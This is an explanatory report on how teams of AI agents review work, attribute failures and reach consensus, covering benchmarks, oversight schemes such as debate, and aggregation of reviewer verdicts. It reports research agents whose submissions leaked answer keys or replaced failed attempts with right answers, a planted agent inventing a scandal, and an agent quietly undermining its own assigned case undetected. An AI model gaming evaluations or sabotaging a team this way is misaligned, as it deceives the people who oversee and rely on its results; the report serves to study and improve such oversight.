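As maintainer, Bob had to decide how far the repair should go. Bob changed the command in gptme and in the template, limited the length of the output in case another project had unusually many files, and corrected its own copy of the code. This took about 25 minutes. Bob then moved the common scripts to one place, which removed 288 lines of duplicate code and let future repairs be made only once.

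Bob claims that no human was involved in the repair, but the same post says that Erik, the person who oversees the agents, reviewed the change to gptme and asked for the length limit. The fault was unusually easy to notice because every run stopped with an error. Gordon would have seen no error if its runs had finished with a few records missing.

Revising code after a review can also make it worse. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but the average score on a set of software tasks did not change significantly. As the title suggests, some revisions damaged code that had been correct.

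Repeated review gives an agent more chances to cause this kind of damage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) notes that one change at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Paddo had no such limit and suspects that some bugs found in later rounds came from earlier fixes.

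### A community of 936 research agents

From August to November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 research agents on a shared platform. The agents produced 936 studies, each with its code and data. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues reported the results in a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes the preprint in detail. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* points out that the laboratories themselves reported how closely they followed this rule.

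The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms, where they shared methods and criticised one another's work. According to Maier, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing. They made 32 such corrections, often within hours. Times Higher Education quotes an agent that announced an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". Public corrections are a good sign, but we can't tell from their number how many wrong claims the agents left uncorrected.

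In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as authors, referees and editor. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Most of the experiment's evidence about review methods comes from this journal.

When the referees stopped because their credit had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious mismatch between code and claims in all three. In one, a program that was supposed to check answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the right answer.

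The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission. It found that answers had leaked into its test and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

### Reading the paper, reading the code and running it

The journal also tested referees that saw only the text of a paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The objection had some basis, since the corrected papers disclosed the weakness, but an editor could learn almost nothing from it. The agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

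A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. An editor who followed up only the major criticisms would therefore have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned a main conclusion.

Times Higher Education quotes the preprint's summary that "executing code and data caught flaws missed by text-only AI review", but the evidence is less direct than this suggests. The editor found the faults in the three submissions by reading the code. The text-only referees were unavailable at the time, so nobody knows whether they would have missed those faults. The guest editor ran scripts to test objections that text-only referees had already raised. These tests show that running the work is a good way to separate serious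 criticisms from harmless ones, but they give less indication of how many new faults it would uncover.

Other evidence supports giving reviewers more than the paper. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of two automated research systems, which had chosen favourable benchmarks, selected results after seeing the test scores, and used artificial data without disclosing it. A language model detected such flaws far more reliably from the logs and code than from the paper alone.

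The same caution applies to praise for the agents' work. In a blind comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' papers about two points higher for rigour, on a ten-point scale, than similar papers by people, but these judges also saw only text. In a separate check, the researchers tried 21 set-ups of text-only judges, and all of them failed a simple test with scrambled words.

Running code again doesn't prove that it is right. The sales script would give $470,000 every time. *No. 034* (Torres, 2026) reports on an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. The results of 85% could be reproduced by computer, but 26 articles contained substantial coding errors. At most 17 articles failed to reproduce, so at least 9 of the 26 reproduced despite their errors.

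*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds and records of each run. Without those, an outside reviewer may be unable to repeat the original experiment exactly.

Even a complete rerun does not establish what the results mean. Of 552 abstracts from the 936-agent experiment that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect, although an experiment can miss an effect because it is too small. In another case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on their use of a model and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a similar result from a review of 72 student research projects, in which agents reliably found technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation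 and context.

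## Finding which agent or step caused a failure

When a team of agents produces a wrong result, the maintainer needs to know which agent caused the error, and at which step. The agents can report one another's errors, but a faulty agent's reports may be unreliable. Engineers studied the same problem in computer hardware. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1967), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, treated a system as a set of units that test one another, and asked when the test results are enough to identify the faulty units.

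In their model, a sound unit always reports correctly on the units it tests, while a faulty unit's reports may be right or wrong. An observer who knows that at most t units are faulty has to identify all the faulty ones from one round of results.

### How many testers it takes

The observer can be sure to succeed only if there are at least 2t + 1 units and each is tested by at least t others.

A system of 2t units is too small because the same test results can fit two different sets of faulty units. For example, each unit might pass the units it tests in its own half of the system and fail those it tests in the other half. If the t units in the first half are faulty, the sound second half would report exactly this, and the faulty units could too. The same results are possible if the second half is faulty, so the observer can't tell which half to repair.

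The other condition has a similar proof. Suppose only t − 1 units test unit U, and all of them are faulty. U may be sound, which makes t − 1 faults, or faulty, which makes t. The faulty testers can report the same result for U in both cases, and a faulty U can send the same reports as a sound one, so the test results can't be used to tell whether U is faulty.

These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. Hakimi and Amin proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (1974) that they are sufficient if no two units test each other.

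The smallest example has three agents in a ring, and at most one of them is faulty. A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A. The table lists every set of results that can occur.

| Faulty agent | A's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| A | pass | pass | fail |
| A | fail | pass | fail |
| B | fail | pass | pass |
| B | fail | fail | pass |
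| C | pass | fail | pass |
| C | pass | fail | fail |

Each faulty agent has two rows because its own verdict can be either pass or fail. No two rows are the same, so the observer can always identify the faulty agent. The one combination missing from the table, three fails, can occur only if at least two agents are faulty. But two faults can also produce a row that matches a single fault. If A and B are both faulty, the results may be pass, pass, fail, and the observer would blame A alone.

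If agents A and B each judge the other faulty, then A, B or both may be faulty. Asking them again doesn't help, because a faulty agent can repeat its accusation. A third agent can settle the dispute if at most one of the three is faulty. Two sound agents would have passed each other, so the faulty agent must be A or B. The third agent is therefore sound, and its verdict on either of them is reliable.

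### Why language models break the rule

All of this depends on sound testers never being wrong, and language models sometimes are. Suppose A wrote the faulty sales script, and B and C are sound. C should fail A but overlooks the missing records and passes it. B correctly passes C, and A wrongly fails B. The results are fail, pass, pass. In the table, those results mean that B is faulty, so C's one mistake has shifted the blame from A to B.

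Such oversights are common, as Song showed by planting errors. If all three agents assume that every sale has a date, they may all approve one another's work, and the observer will conclude that nothing is wrong.

The hardware model is also too pessimistic in treating a faulty unit as unreliable in everything it reports. An agent that made one mistake may still judge other work correctly, or even recognise its own mistake later. So although a team of language models loses the guarantee, it can sometimes identify the agent at fault in cases that the 1967 conditions rule out.

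### Who&When

Diagnosing a failure in an agent team usually starts from a log of everything the agents wrote and did. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains logs of 184 failures from 127 teams that tried to answer practical questions, which often required web searches or work with files. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, each for one question. The remaining logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team with specialists for tasks such as browsing the web and reading files.

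Three experts read the logs and marked the decisive error in each, which Zhang and colleagues define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and discussed those until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same errors using three methods. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split the log in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the error. The table gives the percentage of errors it identified correctly without being given the right answer to the original question.

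| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log was the most accurate way to identify the agent that caused a failure. But on the generated teams, every method was worse than random choice at identifying the step. The headline accuracies, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, come from two different methods, and both are averages that include runs in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task.

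Naming the step is harder than naming the agent, partly because there are more possibilities. A Magentic-One log can have 130 steps but only a handful of agents. Several steps may also contain mistakes, and the judge has to decide which one mattered. On the longest logs, accuracy at naming the step fell to nearly zero. Near misses were more common. When the judge read the whole log, it came within five steps of the error in 43% of the Magentic-One cases.

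Even an unreliable judge can be useful when its verdicts are combined over many failures. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one in Magentic-One that most often made the decisive error. A maintainer could use this result to decide which agent to improve first, although it wouldn't explain any particular failure.

These scores are mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is an old model, but the reasoning models of early 2025 were not consistently better. OpenAI's o1 identified the step that caused the failure more often than GPT-4o did, but in at most 14% of cases. DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o on most measures.

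### Checking each step against a rule

For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task. Some came from Who&When and some from MAST, a catalogue of the ways teams of agents fail. The runs also include customer-service tasks for a shop and incident handling in cloud services. Annotators marked every failure in each run and then the critical one, the earliest failure from which the agents never recovered.

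The critical mistake in a run often comes after earlier ones. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, an average of almost seven each. In one of these runs, Who&When labels a step in which the team took a wrong approach as the cause of failure. Barke and colleagues point out that the team recovered by switching from its web agent to its file agent, and failed only later, when an agent invented a file path.

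This disagreement comes from the definitions. When Zhang and colleagues imagine correcting a mistake, they also adjust the later steps to be correct. This favours early mistakes, including ones that the agents later repaired. A diagnostic tool can therefore lose marks on Who&When for an answer that would be more useful to a maintainer.

AgentRx, the tool that Barke and colleagues built, writes rules that a correct run should satisfy and checks each step against them. Some rules come from descriptions of the agent's tools or from company policy, and apply to the whole run. AgentRx writes others during the analysis, based on the run so far. For example, when a shopping agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, AgentRx wrote a rule that the number must match the product data, recounted the options and recorded the mismatch. Ordinary code checks rules like this one, and a language model checks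 those that need interpretation. A final judge reads the list of violations, with the evidence for each, and chooses the critical step. It can disregard a violation if the rest of the run explains it.

A rule of this kind would expose the fault in the sales script if it required the report and the file to have the same number of records. AgentRx still has to generate that rule, but once it does, the judge receives the exact step and the two counts, 1,000 and 960.

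Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx named the critical step correctly 75% more often, on average, than earlier methods. This gain is relative, so if earlier methods were right 20% of the time, AgentRx would be right 35% of the time.

The annotations also show what kinds of fault to look for. By the published percentages, the critical failure was a misreading of a tool's output in 52 of the 170 runs, a departure from instructions or the plan in 41, and an invalid tool call in only one. Software usually reports an invalid call as an error, whereas an agent can misread valid output and continue without triggering one.

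### Faults behind a right answer

Who&When and AgentRx both start from runs that failed. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, looks for broken rules in successful runs as well. The paper studies four things that a team has to get right:

- needed information must reach the agent that uses it
- the team must accept only sound evidence and count copies of one source once
- shared records must keep what the team has accepted
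- a correct decision must lead to the correct action

In one of Han's runs, the team had to choose between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports supported BETA with a weight of two each. Two reports supported DELTA with a weight of three each, but both were copies of the same news story and should have counted once. The step that admits evidence counted both, which put DELTA ahead by six to four. The team still answered BETA because the agent that combined the reports noticed the copies. An investigator who looked only at failed runs would have missed this error. The error in the sales script could be missed in the same way, since the script gives the right total in any quarter when every sale has a date.

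To know for certain whether a rule had been broken, Han froze runs just before one of these steps and continued each in three ways: unchanged, with one rule broken, and with the rule restored. When the broken rule concerned evidence, the team still gave the right answer in 43 of 72 cases. That rose to 58 of 72 when the agents could write longer answers. The tasks left no way to recover from the other three kinds of fault, so all of those runs failed. Han therefore treats the result as proof that a team can break a rule and still give the right answer, and does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

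Han also sets a standard for when a diagnosis is justified, based on every run that could have produced the available records. If all of these runs break the rule, the records support a violation. If none does, the records rule it out. If only some do, the right verdict is "unknown". Removing records can only add to the set of possible runs, so it can change a definite verdict to "unknown" but never reverse it.

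A language model identified 26% of 288 broken rules from the agents' public messages and final action, and 63% with internal records such as each agent's actual input. Most of the gain came from cases in which information had failed to reach an agent. The model still missed most faults in how the team accepted evidence or kept its shared records.

The same model was also much too confident. Han removed records from 768 cases so that "unknown" was the only justified verdict, but the model gave a definite verdict in 576 of them. When the prompt stated the standard, the model gave a definite verdict in 53 of 533 usable answers. Han calls the comparison inconclusive because more than a fifth of all answers to that prompt were unusable.

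The improved prompt also worked less well on a system that other developers built. Removing irrelevant records left the verdict unchanged in all 287 valid pairs of cases on Han's own tasks, but in only 13 of 28 pairs on the other system. The tasks differed, so the size of this drop is uncertain, but a team that buys a diagnostic tool should test it on its own logs.

### Asking the agents themselves

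In these studies, the judge had taken no part in the run. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, asked the agents that had done the work. Their procedure has five phases:

1. **Hazard space.** A separate language model reads a description of the system and lists every component in which a fault could start. The list includes agents, software, hardware and people.
2. **Self-assessment.** Each agent reviews the part of the session in which it took part. It reports on its own conduct, gives evidence of anything odd that others did, and names any suspects.
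3. **Peer interrogation.** Each agent reads a summary of all the reports, including a list of components that several agents suspect. It can then question the others, with a limit of eight calls to the model.
4. **Private vote.** Each agent marks every component with 1 if it caused the failure and 0 if it did not. An agent that saw no fault can mark them all 0.
5. **Aggregation.** The system adds up the votes and names the components with the highest scores.

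The last phase gives more weight to an agent that accuses itself, on the theory that it knows its own work best. An agent's vote has the weight

w = 0.25 + 0.5 × (1 − d / N),

where N is the number of components and d is the number of places in which the vote differs from one that accuses only the agent itself. With 15 components, an agent that blames only itself has d = 0 and a weight of 0.75. An agent that blames one other component has d = 2, because it leaves itself out and puts the other in, and a weight of about 0.68. This difference is so small that replacing the formula with a plain count of votes didn't change a single result.

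Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the procedure on 121 of the generated teams in Who&When and on their new benchmark, BLAME, which has two settings. In RehabTeam, three agents plan therapy for fictitious children with cerebral palsy who train on a walking robot. Faults can come from an agent, the robot or a parent, and some sessions contain two or five faults at once. In TradingAgents, 12 agents analyse a stock and decide whether to buy it, and one of them has a planted fault, such as the news analyst inventing a corporate scandal.

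The researchers used each model both for the agents and for a single outside judge, which read the whole log and answered once. They also collected votes earlier in the procedure to find out which phases helped. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method named exactly the right component or components.

| Test and model | Outside judge | Vote from own log | After self-assessment | After reading all reports | After interrogation |
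|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5 | 52.1 | 47.9 | 49.6 | 53.7 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 50.4 |
| RehabTeam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3 | 32.0 | 63.3 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 29.3 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 18.7 |
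| TradingAgents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 36.3 | 66.7 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2 | 37.3 | 66.7 | 53.9 | 50.0 |

A private vote taken right after self-assessment beat the outside judge in all nine rows, and the difference was significant in eight. No other stage's vote beat the judge in every row. On average, self-assessment raised the score of the vote based on the log by 8.6 percentage points, reading the other reports lowered it by 12.9, and interrogation raised it by 0.4.

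Self-assessment helped mainly by making the agents more selective. In TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B agents blamed an average of 7.6 of the 15 components when they voted from the log, and 0.5 after writing their own reports. More than half then blamed no component, but those that did blame one were nearly always right. In RehabTeam, DeepSeek's agents never traced a fault to the parent when they voted from the log, but did so in all ten trials after self-assessment. On Who&When, where the logs are short, none of the phases made a significant difference.

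### How sharing misled the agents

In the TradingAgents sessions, the data feed that supplies the fundamentals analyst includes company results from after the simulated trading date. This is unrelated to the planted faults, and many agents mentioned it in their reports.

When the agents voted independently, most of those that accused anyone chose the component whose fault they considered most serious, and that component was usually the faulty one. After reading that many others suspected the fundamentals analyst, DeepSeek's agents tended to add that analyst to their votes without dropping their own suspect. The analyst then received at least as many votes as the faulty component. For four of the six fault types, DeepSeek's committee blamed the analyst in 16 or 17 of 17 trials. GPT-OSS 120B's committee made the same kind of mistake with the market analyst.

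Agents in other panels also conform, but here the conformity was hard to see in individual votes because most of them still included the right answer. The share of DeepSeek cases in which all 12 agents voted identically rose from 0% to 55%, while accuracy fell from 85.3% to 36.3%. A maintainer who took unanimity as a sign of certainty would have been misled.

Unanimity rose in all nine rows of the table, but accuracy fell sharply only in TradingAgents. Without an obvious distraction to agree on, the agents in the other tests lost little accuracy by sharing reports. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest testing whether better instructions could prevent the problem, either by asking for a single cause or by removing the list of shared suspects from the summary.

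Interrogation broke up the agreement but did not restore the agents' original judgement. In TradingAgents, two of the three models regained some of their lost accuracy, but all three stayed 17 to 35 points below the independent vote. In RehabTeam, interrogation lowered accuracy by another 13 to 16 points because agents also began to suspect others that had done nothing wrong.

It also used the most tokens of any phase. For one TradingAgents case, DeepSeek used about 40,000 tokens as an outside judge, 583,000 for self-assessment and an independent vote, and 3.3 million for the full procedure.

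### Do outsiders diagnose best?

In POIROT, the participating agents did better than the outside reviewer, even though self-attribution bias is a good reason to prefer an outsider and each agent saw its own messages as its earlier turns.

The agent that caused the failure doesn't have to identify itself, however, because the other agents vote too. The committee diagnosed failures better than the outside judge, even though most of its members did not. After self-assessment, the average participant's vote was exactly right less often than the judge's answer in seven of the nine rows. On Who&When with DeepSeek, for example, 21% of individual votes were exactly right, compared with 30.6% of the judge's answers and 55.4% of the committee's. Many of the inexact votes were blank or named an extra agent, so they did little harm to the vote total.

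The committee also had an advantage over the judge, because the system that counted its votes used the true number of faulty components and named exactly that many. The judge's prompt didn't give the number, so the judge could do worse by naming one component too many or none at all. This difference matters most in RehabTeam, where the number varied.

The judge may also have been a weak baseline. It scored between 30.6% and 40.5% on Who&When, whereas GPT-4o scored 51.1% on nearly the same cases in 2025 when it read the whole log without being given the right answer. The best committee result in the table, 59.5%, is a modest improvement on that older score. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested no flagship model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so a stronger outside judge might match the committee.

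The independent vote also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the judge in the two BLAME settings, enough for the judge to have answered several times. Anthropic's investigating agents, which had not taken part in the work they examined, succeeded far more often when the system combined the findings of many parallel runs. Making several separate attempts may therefore matter more than having taken part in the work.

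A fair test would give outsiders the same conditions as the participants. For each TradingAgents session, 12 fresh sessions could each receive one agent's instructions and its part of the log, write a report and vote in private. The only difference would be that the messages would not appear as the reviewer's own turns. If the outsiders did as well as the participants, the benefit would come from shorter logs and independent votes. If they did better, self-attribution bias would be reducing the participants' accuracy.

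For now, the results support asking each agent, whether or not it took part, for its account before it sees anyone else's, but not trusting the resulting vote without checking it. In one type of TradingAgents fault, the agent assigned to argue for buying the stock quietly undermined its own case. Neither the judge nor the committee identified it in more than a quarter of trials with any model, at any stage of the procedure.

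## Combining several reviewers' verdicts

Once several reviewers have examined the same piece of work, the team needs a rule for turning their reports into one decision. Four rules are common:

- any reviewer can block the work, as the critics at Isotopes AI can
- the reviewers vote
- the reviewers discuss the work until they agree
- an arbiter, an agent that reads all the findings, issues the verdict, as Cloudflare's coordinator does

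The choice of rule can change the outcome. If one of three critics objects that the sales script may drop undated records, a veto rule stops the script, while a majority vote approves it. A discussion could lead to either result, and an arbiter might open the file and count the records.

### Vetoes and votes

Suppose three reviewers work independently. Each catches 60% of faulty scripts and raises a false alarm on 20% of sound ones.

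If any one reviewer can block a script, the team catches 93.6% of faulty scripts, because all three reviewers miss a fault only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But the team also blocks 48.8% of sound scripts, because all three approve a sound script only 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Under a majority vote, at least two reviewers have to object:

Faults caught = 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%

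False alarms = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

In each line, the first term covers the three ways exactly two reviewers can object, and the second covers the case where all three do. The majority catches slightly more faults than a single reviewer and raises about half as many false alarms.

The better rule depends on how common faults are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 20 of every 100 scripts are faulty, the veto stops about 19 faulty scripts and 39 sound ones, while the majority stops 13 faulty scripts and 8 sound ones. Before rounding, the veto catches 5.8 more faults and raises 30.7 more false alarms, so it is the better rule if a missed fault is more than 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2 scripts in 100 are faulty, a missed fault has to be about 65 times as bad for the veto to be the better rule.

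A majority vote also needs reviewers that each catch more than half of the faults. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century that adding members to a jury makes its majority verdict more accurate if each member is usually right, and less accurate if each is usually wrong. Three independent reviewers with the 27% recall of Song's fresh Claude sessions would catch only about 18% of faults by majority.

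This is a serious problem when reviewers search for faults freely, because a reviewer who doesn't mention a fault is counted as voting against it. Two reviewers who never thought about blank dates would outvote the one who did. Anthropic's code review reduces the problem by having agents vote after the search, so that they have at least read each finding they vote on.

### When reviewers share mistakes

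These figures change if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half the faults are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that half the sound scripts look suspicious, and each reviewer raises a false alarm on 35% of those and 5% of the others. Overall, each reviewer still catches 60% of faults and raises a false alarm on 20% of sound scripts. The table compares the rules, in percent.

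| Rule | Caught, independent | False alarms, independent | Caught, shared mistakes | False alarms, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Any of three | 93.6 | 48.8 | 82.8 | 43.4 |
| Majority of three | 64.8 | 10.4 | 59.4 | 14.5 |
| All three | 21.6 | 0.8 | 37.8 | 2.2 |

The veto's detection rate falls by almost 11 points. The majority now catches slightly fewer faults than one reviewer would, but still raises fewer false alarms.

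Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence when models share mistakes. Researchers at HSE University in St Petersburg asked ten models to label 108 health claims as true, false or disputed. According to the Russian magazine Expert, the three strongest models agreed on 90 of the claims, but 28 of those unanimous verdicts (31%) differed from those of medical experts. In 26 of the 28, the models called a claim disputed when the experts had classed it as true or false. A vote among the three models couldn't correct these errors because all three were too cautious about the same claims.

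### Eight models and 1,404 papers

Larger panels run into a similar limit when they average scores. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average score is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, that is 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6. However many reviewers of this kind a team added, the panel would never be worth more than 1 / 0.3, or 3.3 independent ones.

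Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, reached a similar number by comparing models with people. Panels of up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The researchers could compare the models with people at every stage because the conferences had kept the human reviews, authors' replies, reviewers' discussions and final decisions.

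Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores agree with each other, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

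Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which the models' ratings moved closer together after the models read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw something similar in POIROT, where shared reports increased unanimity and, in one setting, sharply reduced accuracy.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including choosing more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

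They also gave the reviews to nine models acting as area chairs, the senior researchers who decide which papers a conference accepts. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, all nine read the AI reviews and accepted a paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it after reading the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference had those same reviews when it made its decision.

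### People as the yardstick

The whole study measures agreement with human reviewers, who may be wrong. If all eight models gave a paper a low score because of a real flaw that the human reviewers had overlooked, the study would count this as a shared error. Its main measure of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for problems that only the models raised.

Human reviewers often disagree. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) looked at 36,464 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a leading machine-learning conference, each with three public reviews. The correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two was only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rank the papers identically. In a smaller sample, most of the 20 models tested predicted the other reviewers' average better than a fellow reviewer did, with a median correlation of 0.35 compared with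 0.25 for a single human.

Models may also write better reviews than people. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that three former journal editors preferred the AI review in 87% of pairs when King and Worthington compared AI reviews with those of well-paid experts. However, the editors judged only 10 pairs, each with one AI review and one human review. A model that writes better reviews than a person can still add little to a panel of models that notice the same things.

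The finding that eight models are worth about three people therefore measures how well a panel predicts human opinion, not how many real flaws it would find. An experiment with planted errors could measure that directly and show whether people would catch the errors the models share.

### The fact that only one agent knows

Discussion should be most useful when each reviewer has information the others lack. Suppose four agents have to decide whether to send the sales report. All four know that the tests passed and the totals look normal. Only one knows that a till failed to record some dates. If that agent doesn't mention it, or the others give it little weight, the report goes out.

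Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of this kind, known as hidden-profile tasks. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but facts held by individual agents showed that the other was better. After a discussion, each agent voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model.

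Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is below chance, because the shared facts favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The models could evidently weigh the evidence when they had all of it, so the groups lost accuracy in how they exchanged facts or responded to them.

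The same thing happens in human groups. People tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and those with information the others lack either keep it to themselves or stop pressing it once the group seems to agree.

Anthropic also tested the opposite danger, in which an agent trusts a source it should doubt. A listener agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict what the honest scouts reported, but nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%.

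An agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter will do better when the dissenter holds the decisive fact and worse when the dissenter is lying. Anthropic concludes that changing an agent's general level of trust would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. Human institutions make trust depend on the circumstances, for example by giving less weight to testimony from someone with a stake in the outcome.

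In code review, a team can often avoid the choice by asking for evidence that the others can check. An agent that knows about the faulty till can point to the 40 blank dates in the file, and the others can open the file to confirm they are there. A reviewer who disagrees about a paper's importance has no evidence that is as easy to check.

### False consensus in medical teams

The most detailed account of how agents reach agreement comes from medicine. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied six systems in which agents act as medical specialists, discuss a case and settle on an answer. They read logs of the discussions and identified ten kinds of failure, then had a separate agent look for these failures in 14,400 cases, which included written questions and medical images.

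Agents repeated their initial views in 98.42% of cases instead of going back to the evidence. This figure may overstate the problem, since a case counted if even one repetition occurred anywhere in the discussion. In 42.73% of cases, an agent playing a specialist failed to use the knowledge its role called for.

Other failures arose when the systems combined the agents' views. In 28.76% of cases, the systems gave weight to an agent's role instead of its evidence in the final answer. The rate of this bias rose from 35.30% at the first attempt to combine the views to 68.75% at the third. These two figures must come from a different set of cases, because the first is already higher than the overall rate. Some of the increase may reflect which cases needed a third attempt, but the results give little support to the idea that further rounds make a team more careful.

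The systems suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases. Many of the other cases presumably had no correct minority to suppress, so the risk of suppression when an agent is alone in being correct must be higher than 5%. In another 5.48% of cases, the systems left contradictions in the reasoning unresolved. For example, a system might announce a consensus because several agents had picked the same option, even though their reasons were incompatible. A vote on verdicts alone would hide this, so an arbiter also needs to see each reviewer's reasons.

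The auditing agent also made mistakes. Zhu and colleagues had medical experts check 200 of its reports of a failure and 200 of its reports of no failure. The experts disagreed with 48 of the reported failures (24%) and found six failures that the agent had missed. The percentages may therefore be too high for the more common failures.

Teamwork improved accuracy for some combinations of model and dataset, but many teams did worse than a single strong model.

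### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two agents argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest debater an advantage.

Quanta Magazine describes an encouraging early experiment in which two models saw an image of the number 5. One argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model that acted as judge. After six rounds, the judge named the right number 89% of the time, compared with about 59% when it saw random pixels.

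Later results were mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a judge answering alone and with consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Debate worked fairly well when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but without a hidden text it did not consistently beat the judge working alone. Work from 2026 suggests that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

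For agents reviewing code, this suggests a fairly narrow use. An arbiter that can't open the sales file could learn something from two agents that can, because each would have a reason to quote the records that support its side. But counting the records would be quicker and more reliable if the arbiter could open the file itself.

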